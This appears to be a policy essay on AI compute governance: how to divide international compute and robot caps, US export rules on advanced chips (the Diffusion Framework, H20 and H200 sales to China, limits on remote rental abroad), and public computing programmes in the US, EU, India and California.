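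Growiec and colleagues contrast basic income with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital, for example through a public wealth fund. If the second person in the example held a quarter of the robots, that person would also receive 25. But a government could abolish a dividend by changing the budget, whereas it would have to confiscate property to take away people's capital. Owners would also have a reason to lobby for a dividend that grew more slowly than their profits. Growiec and colleagues think either policy could reduce inequality permanently, if the basic income rises with income from capital. They add that people must not be able to sell their basic capital, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

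Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* describes a more pessimistic argument, that democracy and the welfare state may have flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed workers, who could strike. If robots do all the work, people will lose that power, and a basic income will last only as long as the state chooses to pay it. Broad ownership alone might not be enough protection either, so the argument also includes "kill switches" that would let people turn off machines themselves. Plan A gives dividend recipients no such power, although it tries to keep many companies and countries at the frontier so that no small group can take control.

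### Dividing the caps between countries

An international cap has to specify how much compute each country may have, and the amounts depend heavily on the allocation rule. Dividing 100 units between the United States and China by population would give the United States about 20 and China about 80. Dividing them by existing stock would give the United States about 94 and China about 6, if national totals followed the 16-to-1 ratio that the Institute for Progress estimates for leading laboratories.

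The positions change with robots. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that China leads the United States in both industrial and humanoid robots, so dividing robots by existing stock would suit China. Each government would want a rule based on existing stock only for the hardware in which it was ahead.

Plan A's growth limit makes this first division more important, because if both countries' caps grow fourfold every year, the ratio between them stays the same for as long as the agreement lasts. A rule based on existing stock would also encourage both countries to build as much as possible before negotiators counted their stock. Letting the countries sell permits to each other would help, because a country with more permits than it needed could exchange the extra ones for money. But neither government is likely to value permits purely in terms of money if robots and chips also bring military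 strength.

Negotiators have good reason to leave robots out of the main agreement and negotiate their cap a year or two later. The agreement on AI training is urgent, and a dispute over robots could delay it. Negotiators would have to decide what counts as a robot, and no division of the total stands out as the natural compromise. The cap could also split American politics, with one party demanding a strict limit to protect jobs and the other a loose one to create wealth. Waiting would do little harm at first. One purpose of the robot cap is to prevent a country from quickly rebuilding its chip factories if the agreement collapses, and this danger is small while robots are few.

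Waiting too long is also risky. If robots start replacing large numbers of workers before 2032, American voters may demand a national cap while the Chinese government feels less pressure to adopt one. The United States would then have limited itself before negotiations began. Negotiating over compute and robots separately also rules out a possible bargain in which China accepts a smaller share of the compute in return for a larger share of the robots.

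Plan A has no procedure for settling such disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites an example from the story, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The essay argues that governments would hesitate to expose their data centres to destruction by a rival before they knew how they would resolve disagreements. A Plan A author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that research transparency and mutual deterrence would be an improvement even if countries had to muddle through everything else. That may be true of disputes over research techniques, which arise only occasionally, but companies cannot buy or sell permits until governments have agreed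 on the total and each country's share.

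## US rules on who may buy and rent advanced chips

In January 2025, the United States gave most countries a fixed allocation of advanced AI chips without negotiating the shares. It could do this because American export law covers chips made abroad with American technology, as nearly all leading AI chips are. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence. It has since withdrawn the allocations, opened a legal route for sales to China, and restricted how Chinese companies rent chips in other countries.

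### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a week before leaving office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, but exempted favoured buyers. The administration wanted to keep powerful AI away from hostile governments while ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails" (White House, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

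The framework sorted countries into three groups. Buyers in 18 close partner countries, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, could obtain the best chips without a licence if they met certification requirements, according to PolicyRisk. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused. All other countries, including India, Poland, Brazil and Singapore, received an allocation of chips for 2025 to 2027.

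The Bureau measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Each country in the middle group could receive up to 790 million TPP over the three years, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double this limit by signing an agreement with Washington, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*.

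Two exemptions loosened the allocation. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count against its country's total. Data-centre operators could also apply for authorised status. An operator based in the United States or a close partner could then build in most of the world, provided it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power inside that group of countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. An operator based in a middle-group country could get a separate allowance of up to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years. Authorised operators had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, and report on their chips.

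The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also introduced the first American export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The control applied to certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights, with a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. Without this control, a company that could not buy enough chips to train a model might have acquired a trained model's weights instead. Published weights were exempt because anyone could download them.

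The framework rationed chips by country but did not specify who within each country would get them. It had no auction, so the scarcity rent would have gone to whichever companies obtained licences first, or to Nvidia if it raised its prices.

### A chip allocation as a training ceiling

Nothing in the framework limited the size of a training run, but a country can only train what its chips can compute. Suppose all 50,000 H100s in a country's allocation work on one model for 100 days, at 40 per cent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the chips perform

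50,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

This is above California's threshold for a frontier model and about 170 times MIRI's proposed ceiling. The table uses the same assumptions for other amounts of compute from American rules or reports of their effects. The H200 is a later Nvidia chip with more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed.

| Amount of compute | H100-equivalents | Training compute in 100 days |
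|---|---|---|
| Rental to Chinese companies that needs no licence, per data centre (2026) | 750 | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Small order under the framework | 1,700 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Country allocation | 50,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Country allocation, doubled by agreement | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Authorised operator from a middle-group country | 320,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| H200s held in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

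The implied ceiling is only approximate. A developer that trained for a year instead of 100 days could do 3.65 times as much training with the same chips. It could also rent chips in another country or pool small orders that did not count against the allocation. Algorithmic progress loosens an implied ceiling over time, as it does an explicit one. However, 50,000 chips split among 50 companies would not support a frontier run unless the companies cooperated.

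The allocation would have limited the AI ambitions of a country such as Poland. But it would have done little to slow AI overall, because American companies faced no limit at home and could use their authorised status to expand abroad.

### Withdrawal and the promotion of American exports

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). Industry and several partner governments had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau said it would not enforce the framework but took another 18 months to remove it from the regulations.

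In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign customers. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The programme tries to get countries to buy more computing power from American companies, whereas the framework tried to limit how much each country received. Companies must still obey export controls, which determine who may have chips. The programme mainly gives officials a commercial goal to weigh when they set those controls.

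The programme widens participation only in a limited sense. A government that buys the full package gets capable AI sooner than it could build its own, but depends on American suppliers for updates, spare parts and permission to expand. This may not appeal much to countries that want bargaining power over AI as well as the use of it.

### The H20 payment and the H200 duty

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after earlier American rules barred it from selling its better chips there. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, so it is poor for training, but its fast memory makes it useful for inference. The Trump administration began requiring licences for it in April 2025 and then reversed course. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and its competitor AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip.

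The arrangement had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, and the export control statute prohibits fees for licence applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not issued a regulation to implement the payment.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, 2026). This time the government collects 25 per cent through an import duty. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but those sold under licence pass through the United States on their way to China.

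The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, sets out that route. Officials now review applications to sell chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second case by case, instead of presuming denial. The H200 qualifies easily, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, barely qualifies. The policy covers only exports from the United States. The Bureau still presumes denial for shipments to China from anywhere else and for sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China.

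An exporter must also show that an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment. The presidential proclamation that accompanied the rule imposes a 25 per cent duty on imports of chips with similar performance, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Because a Taiwanese-made H200 has to enter the United States for its security test, the government can collect the duty when it arrives. The tax therefore falls on an import rather than an export, which avoids the most obvious constitutional objection.

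The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American users have received. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited organisations cannot use the chips remotely. The exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

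The 50 per cent limit is relative, like a limit on the share of compute that a company uses for research, so it rises as American users receive more chips. If they have received a million H200s, China may buy up to 500,000. The limit applies to each product separately, so China could also buy up to half as many MI325Xs as American users had received. It preserves a two-to-one American lead in the eligible chips, far below the 16-to-one ratio that the Institute for Progress estimates for leading laboratories. American companies would have a larger lead overall because they also have newer chips, but the volume limit alone does not guarantee that.

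### What China bought

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them to China and expected no further sales in the near term. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

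An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, so the quarter's reported sales of $2.4 billion would cover about 77,000 chips. Most of the stock in Hong Kong therefore cannot have come from those sales. Some may have been sold in other quarters, or Nvidia may not yet have counted the revenue. The stock is 12 times the three-year allocation that the framework would have given India.

China's refusal to accept Nvidia's H200 chips has limited sales more than US conditions have. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who says China had largely declined to accept the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. The Chinese government wants its technology companies to buy domestic processors.

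### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot buy a chip can often rent one. Export law traditionally covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who logs in to a data centre in Malaysia receives none of these. The Bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as American controls on China tightened, and how operators built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s.

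A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that will give companies based in China, or in other embargoed countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also applies to chips already installed, so an operator that starts serving a large Chinese customer needs a licence even if it had no part in importing them. Operators already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face export restrictions.

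At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to perform the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1. In a year they could perform about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips in one place to train a useful model without a licence, though not one near the frontier.

Chinese companies might try to rent just under the limit at many sites, but they would need about 1,600 separate data centres to replace 1.2 million H100s. The Bureau adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work as a unified whole, so splitting a single training run across sites would not avoid the limit. Unlinked sites could still run finished models for customers, because that work divides easily. The threshold therefore restricts large-scale training more than the use of finished models.

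The exception for "commercial recommender systems" is easier to exploit. Online shops and social networks may rent as many chips as they like for software that only ranks or suggests content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. A Chinese social network could move its recommendation work to rented chips in Malaysia, which would comply with the rule, and use the chips this freed at home to train a language model.

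The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion to China unusually high there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report monthly. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence to buy chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one, so a measure against smuggling also gives American companies a commercial advantage. The limit on Chinese customers still applies to American companies, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

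Chip exports to about 40 countries already required licences before November, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rule added the five new countries but set no national allocations. Officials decide each application case by case, so a government planning a data centre can no longer calculate in advance how much it will receive, as it could under the Biden framework, although that framework's amounts angered many countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the new rule also removed the authorised-operator scheme and the control on model weights. The rule therefore makes it harder for Chinese developers to train models abroad but drops the framework's protection against the export of finished models.

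### Checks by cloud providers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs that could produce models useful for cyberattacks. The proposal covered only American providers, while the remote-access rule reaches foreign providers through the chips they own.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out four roles for companies that rent out compute. As securers, they protect the chips and the models on them from theft. As record keepers, they record who uses how much compute. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether their activities match what they have declared. As enforcers, they refuse or cut off customers who break the rules. A government could reach thousands of developers through a few large providers, which already record usage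 for billing.

The American rules assign all four roles in some form. The H200 conditions make the Chinese buyer a securer, since it must describe its physical security and control remote use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule requires exporters to obtain records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether a customer from another country has Chinese owners. If the data centre cannot or will not supply them, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. An operator without a licence must refuse Chinese demand above the limit.

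These checks work best on a company that rents under its own name. A customer in Singapore might pass every ownership test and then train a model for a Chinese client. The rule covers such indirect access, but the operator would have to know what its customer was doing for somebody else. An operator can tell from logs of chip-hours that a large training run is probably under way, but not who will receive the model. Learning more would require inspecting code and data, which customers reasonably want to keep private.

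The Bureau's legal authority is also uncertain. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over cloud access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule. The Bureau also claims that some remote access has been illegal since October 2023, when it prohibited exports to third countries "for" Chinese companies. In its reading, that prohibition would cover exporting chips for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute. Companies that relied on the earlier advice may well challenge this reading in court.

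### Evidence on restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that compute is the input China finds hardest to replace. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Bureau's head, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. Chinese output has probably grown since, but even several times that number of chips, each weaker than an H200, would not match the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. These companies probably would not rent so much abroad if they could get enough chips at home. The 16-to-one gap between leading laboratories also fits the view that controls have worked, though American companies' greater access to capital must explain part of it.

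The same evidence shows how much the controls have let through, and smuggling adds to that amount. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, American prosecutors unsealed a case involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* (2026) by the hardware vendor Introl. At $31,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or 5 per cent of the 100,000 at the low end of Scher and colleagues' range for total smuggling. Such cases prove that large schemes exist but are weak evidence of how many go undetected.

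Whether leakage is an argument against the controls depends on the alternative. If the controls have kept Chinese laboratories a few months further behind despite smuggling and renting, closing those routes should widen the gap. ChinaTalk titled its analysis of the rental trade *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. But Chinese models are too close to the frontier for the controls to be called a ceiling on Chinese capability.

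Bornstein and Bedi argue that scarcity pushed DeepSeek towards more efficient methods. Even if it did, DeepSeek published those methods, so American companies with many more chips could use them too. This weakens the claim that the controls backfired on the United States.

### Evidence on diffusion

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued for months that keeping American chips out of China would benefit Chinese chipmakers. Companies that build their software around Nvidia's products find it expensive to switch, and every sale Huawei loses leaves it less money for research. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release (2026), Kessler defended the H200 policy on similar grounds, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

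Beijing's response supports one half of this argument and undermines the other. The Chinese government would have no reason to hold up 600,000 H200s unless it thought imports harmed its own chip industry. But because it can block the imports, American companies may get neither the sales nor Chinese dependence on their chips. It can also let in just enough chips for its best developers and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei, which would give China both more AI capability and a protected chip industry. Several companies each received about 10,000 H200s, which might be the beginning of such a policy.

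The commercial cost of restriction also depends on chip supply. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other buyers were waiting for its newest chips. If she is right, Nvidia can sell each chip withheld from a data centre serving China to another buyer, and restriction costs American industry very little for now. The market-share argument would be stronger if supply caught up with demand or if Chinese factories began producing enough chips to export.

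The case for diffusion looks stronger for countries other than China. Under the 2025 framework, a university in Warsaw and a state-backed company in a country known for smuggling would have drawn on allocations of the same size. Limiting both helped prevent diversion, but it also withheld compute from many people who posed no danger and gave their governments a reason to look for suppliers outside American control. Huawei's output was small by Kessler's estimate, so there was little for them to buy in 2025, but governments can still plan around a supplier that does not yet deliver many chips.

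The H200 rule requires that exports not delay American orders, which implies that chips sold abroad may compete with purchases at home. But the rule doesn't reserve any of the chips that stay in the country for smaller buyers, so a US university or start-up would benefit only if it could pay the market price.

### One licence for several goals

Security is the stated reason for all these rules, but officials also expected the H200 policy to protect American market share and bring in money. Access to chips has also become part of the trade relationship between the United States and China. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire the same month, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported. Trump and Xi met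 in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect.

Tinbergen's rule helps explain why the policy has changed so often. A government can use licensing to pursue security, sales or a concession on minerals, but it makes only one decision on each shipment, to approve or refuse it. The H200 policy adds some instruments: a volume limit that protects the American lead, a duty that raises revenue, and laboratory tests that check that the chips are what the exporter claims. The government must still decide whether a particular Chinese company should have 50,000 H200s.

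Using chips as diplomatic leverage is particularly hard to combine with security. The government must be prepared to lift a restriction for it to be useful in a negotiation, but it should keep any restriction that prevents a serious danger, whatever China offers. (If it traded access for safety commitments, as Chips for Peace proposes, it would at least be asking for something that reduces the danger.) Different parts of the American government seem to have had different goals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. Agencies don't usually announce this about their own regulations.

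### Whether a share of sales weakens the security test

A 25 per cent duty might discourage a few purchases by raising the price, but it does not make an H200 any less useful to a Chinese laboratory. The payment does not compensate for the danger of a risky sale, and the government has no security reason to charge for a harmless one. The duty also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales, which is unrelated to the security risk that licensing officers are supposed to assess.

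The effect resembles the treasury's interest in a looser cap on permits, but the sums are much smaller relative to the budget. The duty would have raised $600 million in the quarter to October if it applied to all $2.4 billion of sales. Four such quarters would bring in only about 0.05 per cent of annual federal revenue. It is hard to believe that the US Treasury would knowingly accept a serious military risk for that amount. Nvidia had far more at stake, and its lobbying probably influenced the policy more than the duty did.

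The clearest evidence of a weakened test comes from three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Careful review of remote users and corporate ownership takes time, so this pressure could well have let through sales that a slower process would have stopped. But revenue is only one possible motive. Kessler may have wanted to help Nvidia, satisfy the president or improve relations with China, and he had publicly defended the sales on their merits.

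The November rule is weak evidence that the administration still puts security ahead of revenue. The administration tightened controls despite a forecast loss of tens of billions of dollars to Nvidia, but it collected nothing from the trade it restricted, because chips that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia never enter the United States and so incur no import duty. It left the H200 route, from which it collects 25 per cent, legally open.

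Under the H20 arrangement, companies negotiated a payment in return for permission to export, which made it hard to tell whether the government approved sales on security grounds or for the money. The H200 duty has a fixed rate set by a separate proclamation, so an exporter cannot improve its chances by offering to pay more. But the government still receives nothing when the Bureau refuses a licence, which gives it a financial reason to approve. Congress could weaken that incentive by keeping the proceeds out of the Commerce Department's budget and requiring the Bureau to publish how many chips it approves and on what grounds. Outsiders could then see whether approvals rose because the buyers had become safer or for some other reason.

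## Public computing programmes for researchers and smaller firms

Export licences determine who may buy advanced chips, but they don't help universities and start-ups that cannot afford them. Governments can widen access further by paying for computing time. The United States and the European Union fund time for researchers and small companies, India subsidises time on private companies' chips, and California has passed a law to plan a public cluster, CalCompute. No user can yet train a frontier model through these programmes.

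### What the four programmes offer

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has run as a pilot under the National Science Foundation (NSF) since January 2024. It is a network of public bodies and companies that contribute computing time, data and models. American researchers and teachers apply with a project, and successful applicants get access to some of these resources. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to run the network and make the successful parts of the pilot permanent. But according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*, Congress has not given NAIRR permanent status, and senators reintroduced a bill to do so this year.

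The EU has 19 "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with extra support for AI users. At least ten of them were still waiting for new machines in January 2026, according to a presentation by Axner (2026). Companies can apply for three sizes of award, measured in GPU hours (one AI processor running for one hour). IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), from the Czech national supercomputing centre, gives the amounts:

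- Playground awards are a fixed 5,000 GPU hours, and applicants hear back within two working days.
- Fast Lane awards are 10,000 to 50,000 GPU hours, with a decision in four working days.
- Large Scale awards are 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU hours, after a peer review that takes about two weeks.

All three are free for small AI companies, while larger ones pay for what they use, according to LUMI, the supercomputer in Finland. Applicants must be based in the EU or in certain associated countries.

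The EU also wants up to seven much larger "gigafactories". Private consortia would build and run them, and public authorities would commit in advance to buying some of the computing time. The *Tender Specifications* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, set a minimum of 75,000 H100-equivalents for a medium-sized site and 100,000 for a large one. Each site would open with a third to two-fifths of its minimum. The expansion depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed.

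The tender has gone slowly. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the deadline had moved to 3 December because nobody had bid. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave medium-sized projects until 4 February 2027 and kept the 3 December deadline for large ones. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, however, reports that large projects have until 30 December. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, blamed the November postponement on governments needing time to arrange funding and contracts. The lack of bids in October is weak evidence of low interest, since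 consortia have no reason to submit weeks early, and TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes several that were still preparing bids in November.

India's government, through its IndiaAI Mission, signs up private data centres and pays part of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 the scheme included about 38,000 processors of various types, at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour.

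CalCompute, California's proposed public computing cluster, has no chips. The state's law of September 2025, which also defines a frontier model, calls for a consortium to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, and these provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them.

### The largest training run each could support

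Like the calculation for chip export allocations, the table assumes 100 days of training at 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. It counts each GPU hour as an hour on an H100, which overstates the computing power of the older European machines, and counts each Indian processor as one H100.

| Source of compute | H100s busy for 100 days | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU Playground award | 2 | 7.1 × 10^21 FLOP |
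| EU Fast Lane award, maximum | 21 | 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| EU Large Scale award, maximum | 1,000 | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| JUPITER, the most powerful AI factory | 24,000 | 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| IndiaAI, all processors | 38,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Medium gigafactory, complete | 75,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Large gigafactory, complete | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

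NAIRR is missing because its capacity is spread across many providers' machines, which also serve other users, so no one could use the total for a single training run. The Indian figure is an upper limit because the processors sit in different companies' data centres and could not easily be combined to train one model.

Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the largest runs have since grown fivefold a year, they would reach about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. Doing such a run in 100 days would take about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The growth extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but even so a complete large gigafactory would fall well short. The EU plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and give them up to 18 months to open, so even the first phase may not be running until the second half of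 2028. A consortium may, however, use its own money to build a site larger than the minimum.

JUPITER could train a model like Llama 3 405B in about seven weeks if it did nothing else, but many users share it. The largest award available to a European start-up would support nearly as much training as DeepSeek-R1 needed, so the start-up could produce a useful general-purpose model. Fast Lane and Playground awards are suitable for adapting existing models, running them, and experimenting with small ones.

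### How much of a gigafactory the public would get

Public funding would buy only a small share of a gigafactory's computing time. For the first phase of a large site, the EU would pay €200 million over five years, and the participating countries would pay at least as much. At an illustrative price of €2 per H100 hour, including support, the minimum total of €400 million would buy 200 million hours, or 40 million a year. That is enough to run about 4,600 chips continuously, or 11 per cent of the site's 40,000.

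Initially, 60 per cent of the public time at large sites would go to development platforms, on which people can train models, and 40 per cent to ready-made AI services. That leaves 24 million chip-hours a year for development. If public users put a full year's hours into one 100-day training run, they would have 10,000 chips and about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than was used to train Llama 3 405B. Under the tender, operators need only make their best efforts to accommodate such exceptionally large jobs.

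The operator would sell the rest of the time to commercial customers. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, therefore thinks the gigafactories look more like a public subsidy for private enterprise. The subsidy is limited, though, because the EU pays for no more than 17 per cent of the computing equipment and the consortium must finance the site and its running costs.

### Having compute and being able to use it

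An award of 2.4 million GPU hours would be enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 8 trillion tokens. To use the award, a start-up would have to collect and clean that much text, have the right to train on it, and employ engineers who could keep a thousand chips working together for months. If poor software reduced the chips from 40 to 20 per cent of their peak speed, the award would cover half as much training.

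The programmes increasingly pay for these other inputs. EuroHPC JU wants to buy more than raw chip time from the gigafactories, and distinguishes three layers of service. The most basic gives experts direct access to processors, storage and scheduling software. The next adds ready-made tools for training and testing models, and suits most scientists. The third offers finished models that a small company or public office can use without AI specialists. Fast Lane users also get expert help from the AI factory.

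NSF is spending $100 million on up to ten regional hubs. According to its announcement, the money pays for coordination, technical staff and training for university teachers, while states, universities, companies and philanthropists provide the machines. This stretches federal money further, but regions with rich universities and generous donors may find it easier to raise their share. NSF says access is "highly uneven across the nation", and a matching requirement could preserve some of that unevenness.

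Electricity supply limits the largest projects. A complete large gigafactory needs at least 150 megawatts for its computing equipment, and money for chips is of little use at a site that cannot get a grid connection. A small laboratory that rents time on a shared cluster leaves the power supply to the operator, which is one of the main advantages of renting over receiving a grant to buy hardware.

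### Who has received the compute

Evidence on results is limited. NSF says the NAIRR pilot has supported more than 800 research projects and thousands of innovators and students, and that more than 25 companies have taken part. These figures show the pilot's reach, but not how much compute each project used, what it produced, or whether the researchers would have found the compute elsewhere. If class exercises and large experiments both qualify as projects, they also count equally in the total.

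Evaluators could answer some of these questions cheaply by studying peer-reviewed programmes. Reviewers score the applications, so evaluators could compare projects that narrowly won an award with those that narrowly missed one. If the winners later published more, released better models or raised more investment, the compute probably helped. Comparing all users with non-users would be misleading, because stronger teams are more likely to apply and to win.

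Demand for large public facilities is also uncertain. According to Virkkunen, the EU expected four or five gigafactory proposals in its first consultation and received 77. But these came from prospective builders, not from users who had committed to the sites. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, a summary of another outlet's reporting, cites industry experts who say very few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models. The experts put current demand at about 30 per cent training and 70 per cent use of finished models, and complain that the tender requires an equal split.

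That complaint is only partly right. The equal split applies only to the time that public authorities buy at medium-sized sites, and later contracts can change it. The development platforms may also run finished models. The worry about demand is harder to answer because it comes from potential investors, who would lose money if the customers didn't come, though they may also be bargaining for better terms.

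### What the compute is for

Some supporters of public compute want it to help smaller firms compete with the largest AI companies. Others want better science, more safety research, or independence from foreign suppliers. Each aim calls for a different way of dividing time on the same machine.

A programme with 2.4 million GPU hours could make one Large Scale award, 48 of the largest Fast Lane awards, or 480 Playground awards. The Large Scale award might create a new competitor, while the Playground awards would let far more people learn and try out ideas, though none would be large enough to train anything close to a commercial model. India took the first approach in 2025, when it assigned 4,096 H100s to one start-up, Sarvam AI, to build a language model for the country. In 100 days those chips could do about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the compute of the largest European award.

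How a programme chooses its users matters as much as the size of its awards. Peer review by scientists favours science, but it also favours established groups that know how to write proposals. First come, first served is quick and suits newcomers with small projects, but it gives no priority to important work. Charging for access favours users who expect to earn money from their models. At 65 rupees an hour, 2.4 million hours would cost an Indian start-up about $1.8 million. A company with investors might be able to afford that, but most university departments could not. The European start-up would pay nothing but would need a panel's approval.

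None of these rules favours safety research. Safety research mostly benefits people other than those who do it, so safety researchers will be outbid at market prices, and a panel that judges commercial potential will rank them low. A government that wants more safety work would have to reserve computing time for it or make it a criterion in the review. California's law says CalCompute should advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but the consortium still has to turn these words into rules for choosing projects.

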